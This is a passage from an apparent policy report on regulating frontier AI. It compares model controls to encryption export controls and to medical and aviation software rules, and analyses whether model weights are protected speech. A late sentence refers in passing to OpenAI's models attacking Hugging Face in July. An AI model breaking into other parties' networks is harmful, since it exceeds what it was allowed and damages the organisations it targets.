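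The bill as introduced could also leave a gap between state and federal requirements. Its ban on state obligations has no delayed start date, while large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. California already requires such frameworks. If the ban covers existing laws, as Trahan's office says it should, neither state nor federal law might require a developer to have a framework for some months. The word "new" in the ban might exempt existing laws, but that would be open to legal dispute.

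Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November, she released an outline that would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but keep stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject a bill that overrode stricter state laws and is drafting his own testing and audit bill that would keep them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build better models with little human involvement.

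Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. That improves the prospects for a federal floor, compulsory testing and the Kill Switch Act, whose sponsor has joined his party's House leadership. But Trump can veto any of these bills, and his administration has consistently preferred voluntary arrangements. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. New York's and California's laws will both be in force by that date.

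## What happened when governments controlled software

Opponents of model controls, Casado among them, often point to encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software for decades and gave up most of the restrictions in 2000. Supporters can point to aircraft and medical equipment, where regulators routinely examine the software. An international control on hacking tools began in 2013, and the United States took eight years to add it to its own rules.

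### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War its users were mostly armies and governments, and the US State Department put it on the Munitions List alongside weapons. Exporters needed a licence for each sale, naming the product and the customer. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that the munitions law let officials block a sale even if the buyer could get similar equipment from another country. Both opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in exporting.

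In the 1970s, academics developed public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The government then sought the kind of power over cryptographic research that it claimed over nuclear research. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers show their papers to the agency voluntarily. After failing to control the research, the government turned to controlling products.

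No law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, but export rules weakened it there anyway. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for American customers would have cost extra and shown foreign buyers that theirs was weaker, so companies tended to sell everyone the exportable version.

The dispute then centred on key length. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. In 1992, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quicker approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could crack a message with a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to crack one with a 56-bit key, the US standard for protecting unclassified government data. In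 1993, the government offered an 80-bit replacement called Clipper, with a trap door that let officials read messages, but few people adopted it.

### A program printed as a book

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991. He gave it away because he feared that Congress would soon require trap doors in all such software. PGP used far longer keys than the export rules allowed, and it quickly spread abroad. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegal export. Zimmermann stated in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that officers detained him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and questioned him without his lawyer.

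MIT Press meanwhile prepared to publish the program's source code as a book, in a typeface a scanner could read. In January 1995 it asked the State Department to confirm that the book fell outside the export rules. When it got no answer, it wrote again with a ten-day deadline, then published in March. Zimmermann (1995) explained in *Author's preface to the book "PGP Source Code and Internals"* that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. The State Department had already cleared another book containing encryption code. But when the engineer Philip Karn asked to export essentially the same code on a floppy disk, the department ruled the disk a defence article.

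Prosecutors closed the PGP investigation in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book influenced them. One of the prosecutors, William Keane, warned in a newspaper comment, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export" (forwarded to a mailing list in McCullagh 1996, *Zimmermann case is dropped*).

In 1997, activists used the same method for a new version of PGP. They bought its source code as 6,000 pages in 12 printed volumes, took them to Norway and scanned them, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) recounts that about 80 volunteers then corrected the scanning errors until the program compiled. By then an illegal copy of the electronic version had already appeared on a Dutch server, but the scanning project gave Europeans a legal one.

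### From the Munitions List to the rules of 2000

In November 1996, President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. His order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), exempted encryption from Commerce's usual requirement to consider whether foreign companies sell comparable products, on the grounds that exports could harm national security even where foreign equivalents existed. The order also justified controlling encryption software by its "functional capacity" rather than by any information it might convey. Supporters of controls on model weights now make similar arguments.

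Over the next three years, the government relaxed the limits step by step.

| Date | What became easier to export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits | Approved algorithms |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys | A promise to develop "key recovery" within two years |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys, and longer keys for banks, insurers, health companies and online merchants | A single government review |
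| January 2000 | Keys of any length | A single review for most products; a licence for many sales to foreign governments |

Under key recovery, a third party would hold a spare key that officials could obtain through legal procedures. It was a milder version of Clipper, and the government had dropped the requirement by 1998. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) announced the last step on 16 September and called it a simplification. Encryption exports to seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism remained banned.

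The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000) controlled freely published source code less strictly than finished products. Anyone could post such code on the internet after telling the bureau where to find it, which officials estimated would take five minutes. If someone in an embargoed country then downloaded the code, the posting alone would not count as a knowing illegal export.

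### Why the government gave way

Foreign competition is the most familiar explanation. In June 1999, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues reported in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* that more countries were developing encryption products. They had collected information on 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). That number does not show how good the products were or how many people bought them, and Clinton had already said in his 1996 order that foreign products need not change the policy. These products became a problem for the government mainly because American companies were losing sales to them, or feared they would.

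The evidence for that commercial pressure is good. In the January 2000 rule, the government promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption. The EU did so in June, and the United States made similar changes in July. The controls also affected the armed forces, which wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with strong security. Companies had little reason to build it if they could not export it.

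Congress added to the pressure. By 1999, five House committees had approved versions of a bill to free encryption exports, and Diffie and Landau think the administration changed its rules to keep Congress from passing a law that took away its control over those exports. They may overstate the threat, because two of the committees had made the bill much more restrictive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Vice President Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

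Litigation probably mattered too, though its effect is harder to separate from other causes. Courts disagreed over whether the controls violated free speech, and a federal appeals court ruled against the government in May 1999. The new rules let the government ask the courts to drop that case before a larger panel could decide it. Officials said they had also written the rules partly to account for open-source software. The old system required an identifiable manufacturer to license, and a program shared by volunteers in many countries didn't have one.

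Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judged them successful for forty of their fifty years. The controls also did lasting harm. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick both sides of a connection into using them.

### The encryption controls that remain

The government never removed encryption from the Commerce list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *Encryption items*, as it stood in February 2025, still requires a licence to export strong encryption to any country except Canada, but exceptions cover most products. Ordinary consumer products are exempt from these special encryption controls once the government or the company has classified them. Under the bureau's *License Exception ENC*, exporters of more sensitive items, including network infrastructure, unpublished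 source code and products customised for governments, must request an official classification and report sales twice a year.

Export rules no longer cover published source code, except that anyone who publishes non-standard encryption code must notify the government. The remaining controls apply to companies that have customers to report. The government stopped trying to control the strength of the encryption programs that individuals abroad could obtain.

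### The control on hacking tools

In the early 2010s, researchers found that governments were using commercial spyware, such as the Anglo-German FinFisher and products from the Italian company Hacking Team, against journalists and dissidents. In December 2013, the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and technology with military uses, agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". The term covers software that evades a computer's defences and then extracts or changes data, or makes a program run an outsider's instructions.

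The drafters controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself because otherwise a victim who carried an infected phone across a border could have become an exporter. The control on technology caused most of the problems, because it could cover an explanation of how to exploit a flaw.

The EU adopted the control at the end of 2014. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It would generally have refused licences for tools that used zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to the foreign company that had to fix it. The proposal could also have affected companies that test their own networks with tools much like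 an attacker's, and multinationals that share information about attacks with staff abroad. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and shelved the draft.

The United States went back to the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and narrowed the definition of the controlled tools. The Commerce Department published a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. It allows most exports of cybersecurity tools without a licence, but exporters still need one for many sales to governments of countries that raise security concerns, such as China and Russia. They also need one if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission.

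The second attempt produced a rule that security companies could accept, because it depended less on what a tool could do and more on who was buying it and why. It is less clear whether the rule has reduced the abuse of spyware. Italy had licensed Hacking Team's exports, and Israel had licensed those of NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware was found on the phones of journalists and activists. Both governments knew who the sellers were and could have refused, but they lacked the political will, and a better definition of intrusion software would not have changed that. In November 2021, the United States restricted NSO's access to American technology, a measure that needed no such definition because it targeted a particular company.

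### Software that regulators examine routinely

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software errors, and several of them died. The FDA now treats software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease, even when it isn't part of a machine. Congress excluded most fitness apps and administrative programs in 2016 because they have other purposes. The same calculation can therefore need clearance in one product but not in another.

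This record includes neural networks. By mid-2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. It already decides whether companies may sell products built on trained weights, and nobody claims that it is licensing mathematics. Most makers can show that their device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market instead of running a large trial. A 2022 law also lets the FDA approve a plan of future changes along with a device, so the maker can retrain the software within agreed limits without applying again. These methods suit a program with one task, such as finding tumours in a scan, better than a general-purpose model.

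The FAA sets stricter requirements for flight software whose failure could do more harm. The software standard DO-178 has five levels, from programs whose failure could bring down an aircraft to those whose failure would have no effect on safety. At the highest level, developers must test the code's individual decisions in great detail, while the lowest level sets no objectives. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after FAA-certified flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Regulators were then able to ground the whole fleet until Boeing had changed the software, because an aircraft has an owner and needs an airport.

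The European Union has extended product law to ordinary software. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, except those with their own rules, such as medical devices and aircraft. Manufacturers must design products securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Most may assess their own compliance, but some, including firewall makers, need an outside assessor. Manufacturers had to start reporting actively exploited flaws in September 2026, and the main duties take effect in December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

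The act does not apply to free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It creates a category called "open-source software stewards" for organizations such as foundations that support widely used projects. Stewards have light duties and face no fines. A company that builds a free component into its product must check the component and is responsible for the whole product.

The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes a similar distinction. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and its preamble excludes source code because it is pure information.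 A manufacturer that uses free software in a commercial product is liable if that software causes harm. Gomes notes that businesses deploying modified AI models will also carry this liability.

Ramaswamy and Perault want a similar arrangement for AI, in which the seller of the finished product is responsible and the open developer is mostly exempt. But the European exemptions require software to be non-commercial, not just free, so a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may not qualify. It is also unclear how weights fit into laws that distinguish working products from source code.

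### Encryption and a frontier model on five points

The table compares encryption at the time of the PGP investigation with the most capable models of 2026.

| | Strong encryption in the 1990s | A frontier model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to create | One programmer's unpaid work, for the first PGP | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Cost to copy | Almost nothing | Almost nothing once the weights are out; outsiders have no copy of a hosted model |
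| Rebuilding from a published description | Possible for a competent programmer | Possible only for a rich developer, and then only as a rough equivalent |
| Hardware needed to run it | A personal computer | Specialised chips, though smaller models run on ordinary computers |
| Balance of uses | Mostly protective | Protective and harmful, often through the same ability |

The greatest difference between software like PGP and frontier AI models is cost. Zimmermann wrote PGP "with no funding", so the government could not have identified in advance everyone able to write such a program. The few companies that can afford to develop a frontier model are much easier to find.

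AI models are most like software in how easily they can be copied. At two bytes each, the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. But Zimmermann wanted his program to spread, while the developers of most frontier models keep the weights private for commercial reasons, so a government that wants them kept private is asking companies to do what they already do.

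A programmer in any country could read the academic papers behind PGP and write a compatible program, but a paper about a frontier model does not let its readers reproduce the weights. Printing the weights in a book, as was done with PGP's source code, would not work either, because at 500 numbers to a page Llama 3 70B would fill 140 million pages. Rivals can still train a comparable model. DeepSeek produced R1 while American export controls limited its access to chips, and Gomes takes this as evidence that such controls cannot prevent capable models from emerging. The controls could still have raised DeepSeek's costs or slowed it down, and only a handful of companies can train a comparable model, far fewer than the programmers who could write a version of PGP.

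The hardware barrier also weakens as a frontier model ages, which makes the model more like PGP. Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

The fifth question is whether a government should want control at all. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and officials objected because that person might be a criminal or a foreign government. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that wider use would do more good than harm. Thirteen of the sixteen experts on its panel had security clearances, so nobody could easily say they had not seen the secret evidence. No panel has settled the equivalent question for frontier models. An attacker can use encryption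 to lock a hospital's files, but has to break in by other means first. A frontier model can help find a security flaw, break in through it, or repair it. In this respect models resemble the tools in the intrusion-software dispute more than they resemble PGP.

### What "like software" implies

Regulators could control the software in pacemakers but not the encryption program PGP. Makers of medical and flight software want to sell to hospitals and airlines, which obey the law and will not buy unapproved products, so a regulator can stop a product by refusing to approve it. Encryption rules gave regulators some of this power over American companies, but almost none over people abroad who wanted PGP and could get it free.

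Controlling a hosted frontier model is closer to regulating medical software, because the model has a known provider with customers and revenue to lose. Once a developer has published a model's weights, controlling them is closer to the problem that officials faced when they investigated Zimmermann.

The history of encryption controls is in one way more discouraging for model controls than its outcome suggests. The NSA listened to foreign communications on a huge scale, so it benefited whenever most people used weak encryption, even if a few used PGP. An encrypted message even drew attention when most others were plain. Partial success has no such benefit when a rule is meant to keep a dangerous model from a small group of attackers, because a single copy may be all they need.

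The record also gives less support than opponents claim to the idea that the nature of software makes controls on it fail. The US controls applied to exports. They never stopped Americans from writing encryption software or using it in the United States, so the government never tested anything like a requirement for approval before training a model. The controls ended after years of pressure from companies, legislators and foreign governments, much of which had nothing to do with how easily people could copy a file. AI companies are larger and richer than the software companies of the 1990s, so similar pressure might end a rule on hosted models even if a regulator could enforce it.

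## Whether publishing model weights is protected speech

The US First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. If releasing a model's weights counts as speech, a law requiring government approval before release resembles one requiring authors to submit their books to a censor. If it doesn't, Congress can regulate weights much as it regulates aircraft parts. Courts have not settled the question for weights, and the several appeals courts that have considered it for ordinary computer code disagree.

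### What depends on the answer

American courts test a law more strictly the more directly it restricts speech. If a law does not affect speech, the government needs only a rational reason for it. If a law restricts speech as a side effect of another aim, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. If a law targets speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny. Few laws pass this test, which demands a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

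A licence requirement raises a further problem because it restricts speech before it happens. Courts call this a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional, so the government bears a heavy burden of justifying it. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a federal judge did stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. So the government can sometimes meet the burden for dangerous technical knowledge, at least until that knowledge becomes public.

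A registration or licensing requirement can be a prior restraint even if officials have no discretion to refuse applicants. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, recounts the case of R. J. Thomas, whom Texas convicted in the 1940s for asking oil workers to join a union without first obtaining a state licence. Officials had to grant the licence to any organiser who supplied the required details, but the Supreme Court still struck the requirement down. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, and officials would have no grounds to refuse them. If releasing a model is speech, this requirement is open to the same objection.

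Laws that only require disclosure face an easier test. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal judge found in March 2026 that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment. He treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose between models, which gets less protection than other speech. It is less clear that this reasoning covers the safety plans required by California's SB 53, since few customers choose a chatbot based on its developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. But neither law stops anyone from releasing a model, so neither is a prior restraint.

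Lawyers distinguish First Amendment coverage, which means the government must justify its rule, from protection, which means its justification fails. Several publishers of code have persuaded courts that their code is speech, and therefore covered, but lost because the courts accepted the government's justification.

### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules on encryption required him to get permission before publishing it, and the State Department refused permission for both the program and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. The trial court held that his source code was speech, and suggested that object code was too.

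In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the result on narrower grounds. Two of the three judges held that encryption source code, as cryptographers used it, was speech because they wrote it to state ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. The majority did not address whether object code was speech. The dissenting judge called source code a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics sometimes shared it to show what they had built.

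The panel's opinion has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but before they did, the government relaxed its rules and Bernstein was able to post his work. Other courts have still cited the opinion widely, and Rozenshtein thinks many people in Silicon Valley wrongly remember it as a ruling that all code is speech. Most large American AI developers have their headquarters in California, so the Ninth Circuit is the appeals court most likely to hear their challenges to state law, and it has no binding decision on the point.

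Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. The court said that judges should consider what the code does only when they decide whether the government may restrict it. It chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules on encryption would pass. The decision still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

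Eric Corley published a magazine for hackers and posted a program on its website that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios obtained a court order against him under federal copyright law. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that both the source code and the object code were speech when one programmer shared them with another. The court still upheld the order, reasoning that the law applied because of what the program did to a DVD, regardless of the ideas the code conveyed.

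A year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, the Second Circuit had considered software that told currency traders when to buy and sell, and whose sellers advised customers to follow its signals mechanically. The court held that software sold this way did not appeal to the customer's mind or will, so it was not speech, and the sellers had to register with the regulator like other trading advisers. The Second Circuit thus protects code that one person gives another to understand, but not commands that the recipient is meant to follow without thinking.

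### The Third Circuit's test

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files that let people make guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who lacked a firearms manufacturer's licence. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued, arguing that all computer code is speech.

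A panel of the Third Circuit rejected that argument on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that code can be speech but that courts cannot assume it is, because all code is functional. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of code being restricted communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

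Krause disputed the Sixth Circuit's comparison with a musical score. She wrote that playing music is always expressive, but code can perform a task that expresses nothing. If all code were speech, the government would face constitutional objections to any law against computer viruses. She also rejected the company's claim that its files were speech because they contained information. Aeronautical charts are full of information, but courts have treated them as products, like a compass, because pilots rely on them and do not read them for their ideas.

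The court told judges to consider five things instead of applying a general rule: the code's technical nature, such as whether it is source or object code; how people use it in context; who is communicating through it and with whom; its purpose; and what, if anything, it communicates.

The court did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because the company's complaint had not explained which files could control a printer or what ideas they conveyed. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those details, so the appeals court upheld the dismissal. Two weeks later, a federal judge in Florida adopted the five-part test in another case about digital files, but also found too few facts to apply it. The test has therefore helped governments defeat badly prepared lawsuits.

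In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue for the company that the Third Circuit considered function at the wrong stage. They point out that threats and incitement also cause practical harm, yet the Supreme Court treats them as speech and then asks when the government may punish them. They add that the new test requires the publisher of an unfamiliar kind of file to explain the technology in expert detail before a judge will consider the First Amendment. That second complaint is reasonable, though a company that writes the files is better placed than anyone to explain them.

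New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court requested a response on 24 September and that the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. By 2 December, the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case. They could hear it without deciding the question about code, because the petition's other question is whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey. Unless the Court intervenes, the Third Circuit's test binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

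A challenge to a federal emergency order would probably go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C., where both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would send companies. The appeals court there wrote in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022) that writing and sharing code counts as speech. The government had conceded that point, so it could still contest it in a case about weights.

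### Applying the test to a weights file

To decide whether a file is protected speech, the Third Circuit looks at how people use it, so the same weights can be protected in one person's hands and unprotected in another's. The table compares a public release with an exchange between researchers.

| What the court would examine | Weights posted for anyone to download | Weights that researchers exchange for study |
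|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Numbers that people cannot read directly | The same numbers |
| Use | Most people load the file to run the model | Researchers alter the numbers, look for patterns and compare results |
| Who communicates with whom | Mostly the developer with a machine | One researcher with another |
| Purpose | To give people a working model, and sometimes to promote openness | To test or confirm a scientific claim |
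| What the file communicates | Little without the paper or notes that come with it | The evidence for a finding, which a paper usually states in words |

The public release looks more functional. Most people who download an open-weight model want it to answer questions or run a product, and never look at the weights themselves. They depend on the file much as a pilot depends on a chart. So even if weights are data and not instructions, that alone does not make them speech under this test. Defense Distributed made a similar argument when it called its files "mere information stores" that did not run by themselves.

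Researchers who exchange weights have a stronger claim to protection, because the Ninth Circuit panel counted peer review among the expressive uses of Bernstein's code. The main objection comes from the law professor Orin Kerr, whom both Krause and Rozenshtein quote. Handing someone a new padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. Biologists likewise learn from samples that colleagues send them, and a government can still restrict who may send a dangerous virus to whom. On this view, researchers who exchange weights are sharing the thing they study, and their speech is what they write about it.

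However, the rule excludes only *purely* functional code, and a public release serves both groups. A developer that publishes weights with a research paper, and shows that scientists use them to check its claims, could probably meet the Third Circuit's threshold. A law that restricts weights because the model can break into computer networks targets their function, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, the test under which Corley lost. Preventing attacks on hospitals is plainly an important interest, but the government would still have to show that a narrower rule, such as a short delay or an exemption for research, would not work nearly as well.

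Progress in interpreting weights could strengthen the developer's case. If AI models could translate a frontier model into source code, as they have done with the small Breakout network, a researcher could communicate a good deal to another by sending a weights file. People could still use the file to run the model, so the government would have the same reasons to restrict it.

### Whether weights express anything

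Rozenshtein's 2024 article responds to a group of civil society organisations and academics who had warned the Commerce Department that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment. The Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the group's leaders, also said in its own submission that the government might have to tailor any rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT (2024)).

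Rozenshtein replies that people do not generally use weights to tell each other things. He would still protect the research papers and readable training code that go into making them. He allows for two exceptions. People may have a right to use a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is unreadable. Someone might also release weights as a protest against AI regulation, which would be expressive, but the government could still restrict the release for an important reason unrelated to the protest.

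He gives the first exception little weight because most people use hosted models and do not need the files. That argument was stronger in 2024. By October 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) described open-weight models as surging in popularity in the United States and elsewhere. Some people choose these models so that no provider can see what they ask or change the model without warning, and a hosted model is a poor substitute for them.

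Paradis reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He would give algorithms, the instructions that run a model, only moderate protection, because courts have let governments restrict instructions for making drugs or evading tax. He would protect large language models more strongly because he sees their weights as an encoded collection of human writing. Like editors, developers choose what goes into the collection and how much each part counts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on transcripts from its rival, MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis concludes that laws on the size, development or release of language models must survive strict scrutiny.

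Paradis does not think model weights lose protection because nobody can read the numbers. People cannot read the pits on a CD either, and the First Amendment still protects the music. But a CD player reproduces the recording the musicians made, while a language model produces new text that depends on the prompt, and someone who downloads the model cannot read the material the developer chose. Paradis accepts that models abstract from their sources much more than ordinary compression does, but replies that no Supreme Court decision makes protection depend on this difference. That is true, but the Court has not considered anything like model weights.

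Paradis's step from "weights are speech" to strict scrutiny is weaker. He compares a limit on a model's size to a rule about the colours in an image or the tone of a piece of music. In 1989, the Supreme Court upheld New York City's control over the volume of concerts in Central Park without applying strict scrutiny, because the city was concerned about noise and not about which music people played. A compute threshold likewise applies regardless of the views expressed in a model's output. Strict scrutiny would be more appropriate for a law that forbade training on particular political material. Paradis also limits his claim to language models, excluding those that predict, for example, how proteins fold, and he notes that national security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny.

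A court could avoid choosing between the two views. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, then found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. Judges who were unsure whether publishing weights is protected speech could do the same with a licensing law, and the case would then depend on the government's evidence of danger.

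### A model's answers

A court could decide that weights are part of a machine and still protect the text the machine produces, so the legal question depends on the rule. A ban on posting weights raises the question of whether the file is speech. An emergency order to switch off a hosted model stops people from receiving its answers without stopping anyone from publishing a file, so the question is whether the answers are protected.

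In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 Lawfare article about California's SB 1047, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein consider a model's weights and its answers separately. They argue that weights do not convey a message that their readers would understand. Anyone can read the answers, so they make a different argument about those. The makers of a video game with a story want players to take something particular from it, but the developers of a frontier model want it to be able to say almost anything. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of a beetle that OpenAI's engineers know nothing about, or say that Paul was the best member of the Beatles when nobody at the company agrees. The three conclude that its answers are not a message from any human being, so a rule against giving detailed instructions for a biological weapon does not silence a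 person.

The three scholars regard models as tools for expression, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than speech. They still see limits on government power, and would expect courts to strike down a law that banned AI systems from criticising the government.

Barthold answers by appealing to the rights of listeners. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, because Americans had a right to read it. He thinks a rule on chatbots would also affect what reaches the reader. He also cites a 1959 decision that overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. A seller responsible for the content of every book on his shelves would stock fewer, and the public would have less to read. Barthold thinks vague duties on AI companies would similarly lead them to withhold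 lawful answers.

He also argues that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to do. Özden (2026) takes this argument furthest in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*. Anthropic's employees write a document of principles, which the company calls a constitution, and train its Claude models to follow it. Özden compares this to the work of a website designer whose wedding sites the Supreme Court treated as pure speech in 2023.

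Two Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts. In the social media case, Justice Alito asked whether decisions made by AI are as expressive as human ones when even the programmers do not understand them, and Justice Barrett asked a similar question about a platform that leaves its moderation to an AI tool, according to the Civitas Institute, a policy institute in Texas. A federal judge in Florida went further in 2025. She refused to dismiss, on First Amendment grounds, a lawsuit against Character Technologies by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after conversations with the company's chatbot. The judge wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), a paper on generative AI and free speech, calls the matter unsettled.

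Barthold's argument is persuasive for a chatbot's views on history or politics, because a government that controlled those answers would control what many people read. It is much weaker for the dangers that supporters of model approval emphasise. When a model breaks into a company's network, it sends commands to a computer, and the Second Circuit held in *Corley* that such communication is never protected. The editorial argument also fits badly with abilities the developer did not choose, and OpenAI could hardly call its models' July attack on Hugging Face an editorial decision.

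The listener's argument might still help a developer of open-weight models. Ink and paper are not speech, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, because it singled out the press. Courts could be similarly suspicious of a rule that singled out the tools people use to write and learn. A rule would be easier to defend if it covered only models that testing had shown could do serious harm and left thousands of others available.

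### Licences with safeguards for speech

Vagle accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that lawmakers should include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing them without waiting for an answer. In his view, the protections would take away some of the government's speed and discretion, but would give the system a chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech.

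Courts developed these protections mainly in cases about other media. In 1962, Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and set out what a censorship scheme needs:

- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either approve the film or go to court to stop it.
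- The censor, not the cinema owner, must prove that the law may forbid the film.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief and do no more than keep things as they are.
- The court must decide quickly.

Officials must also apply clear standards. In 1988, the Court ruled against an Ohio city whose mayor could refuse permits for newspaper boxes on public property for almost any reason. A mayor with that power could punish newspapers that criticised him. The decision supports Vagle's approach because it shows that a licence may need safeguards even when the licensed object, such as a metal box, is not expressive. The panel in Bernstein's case relied on both decisions. It found that officials who licensed encryption had almost unlimited discretion, that some applications had no firm deadline, and that applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal.

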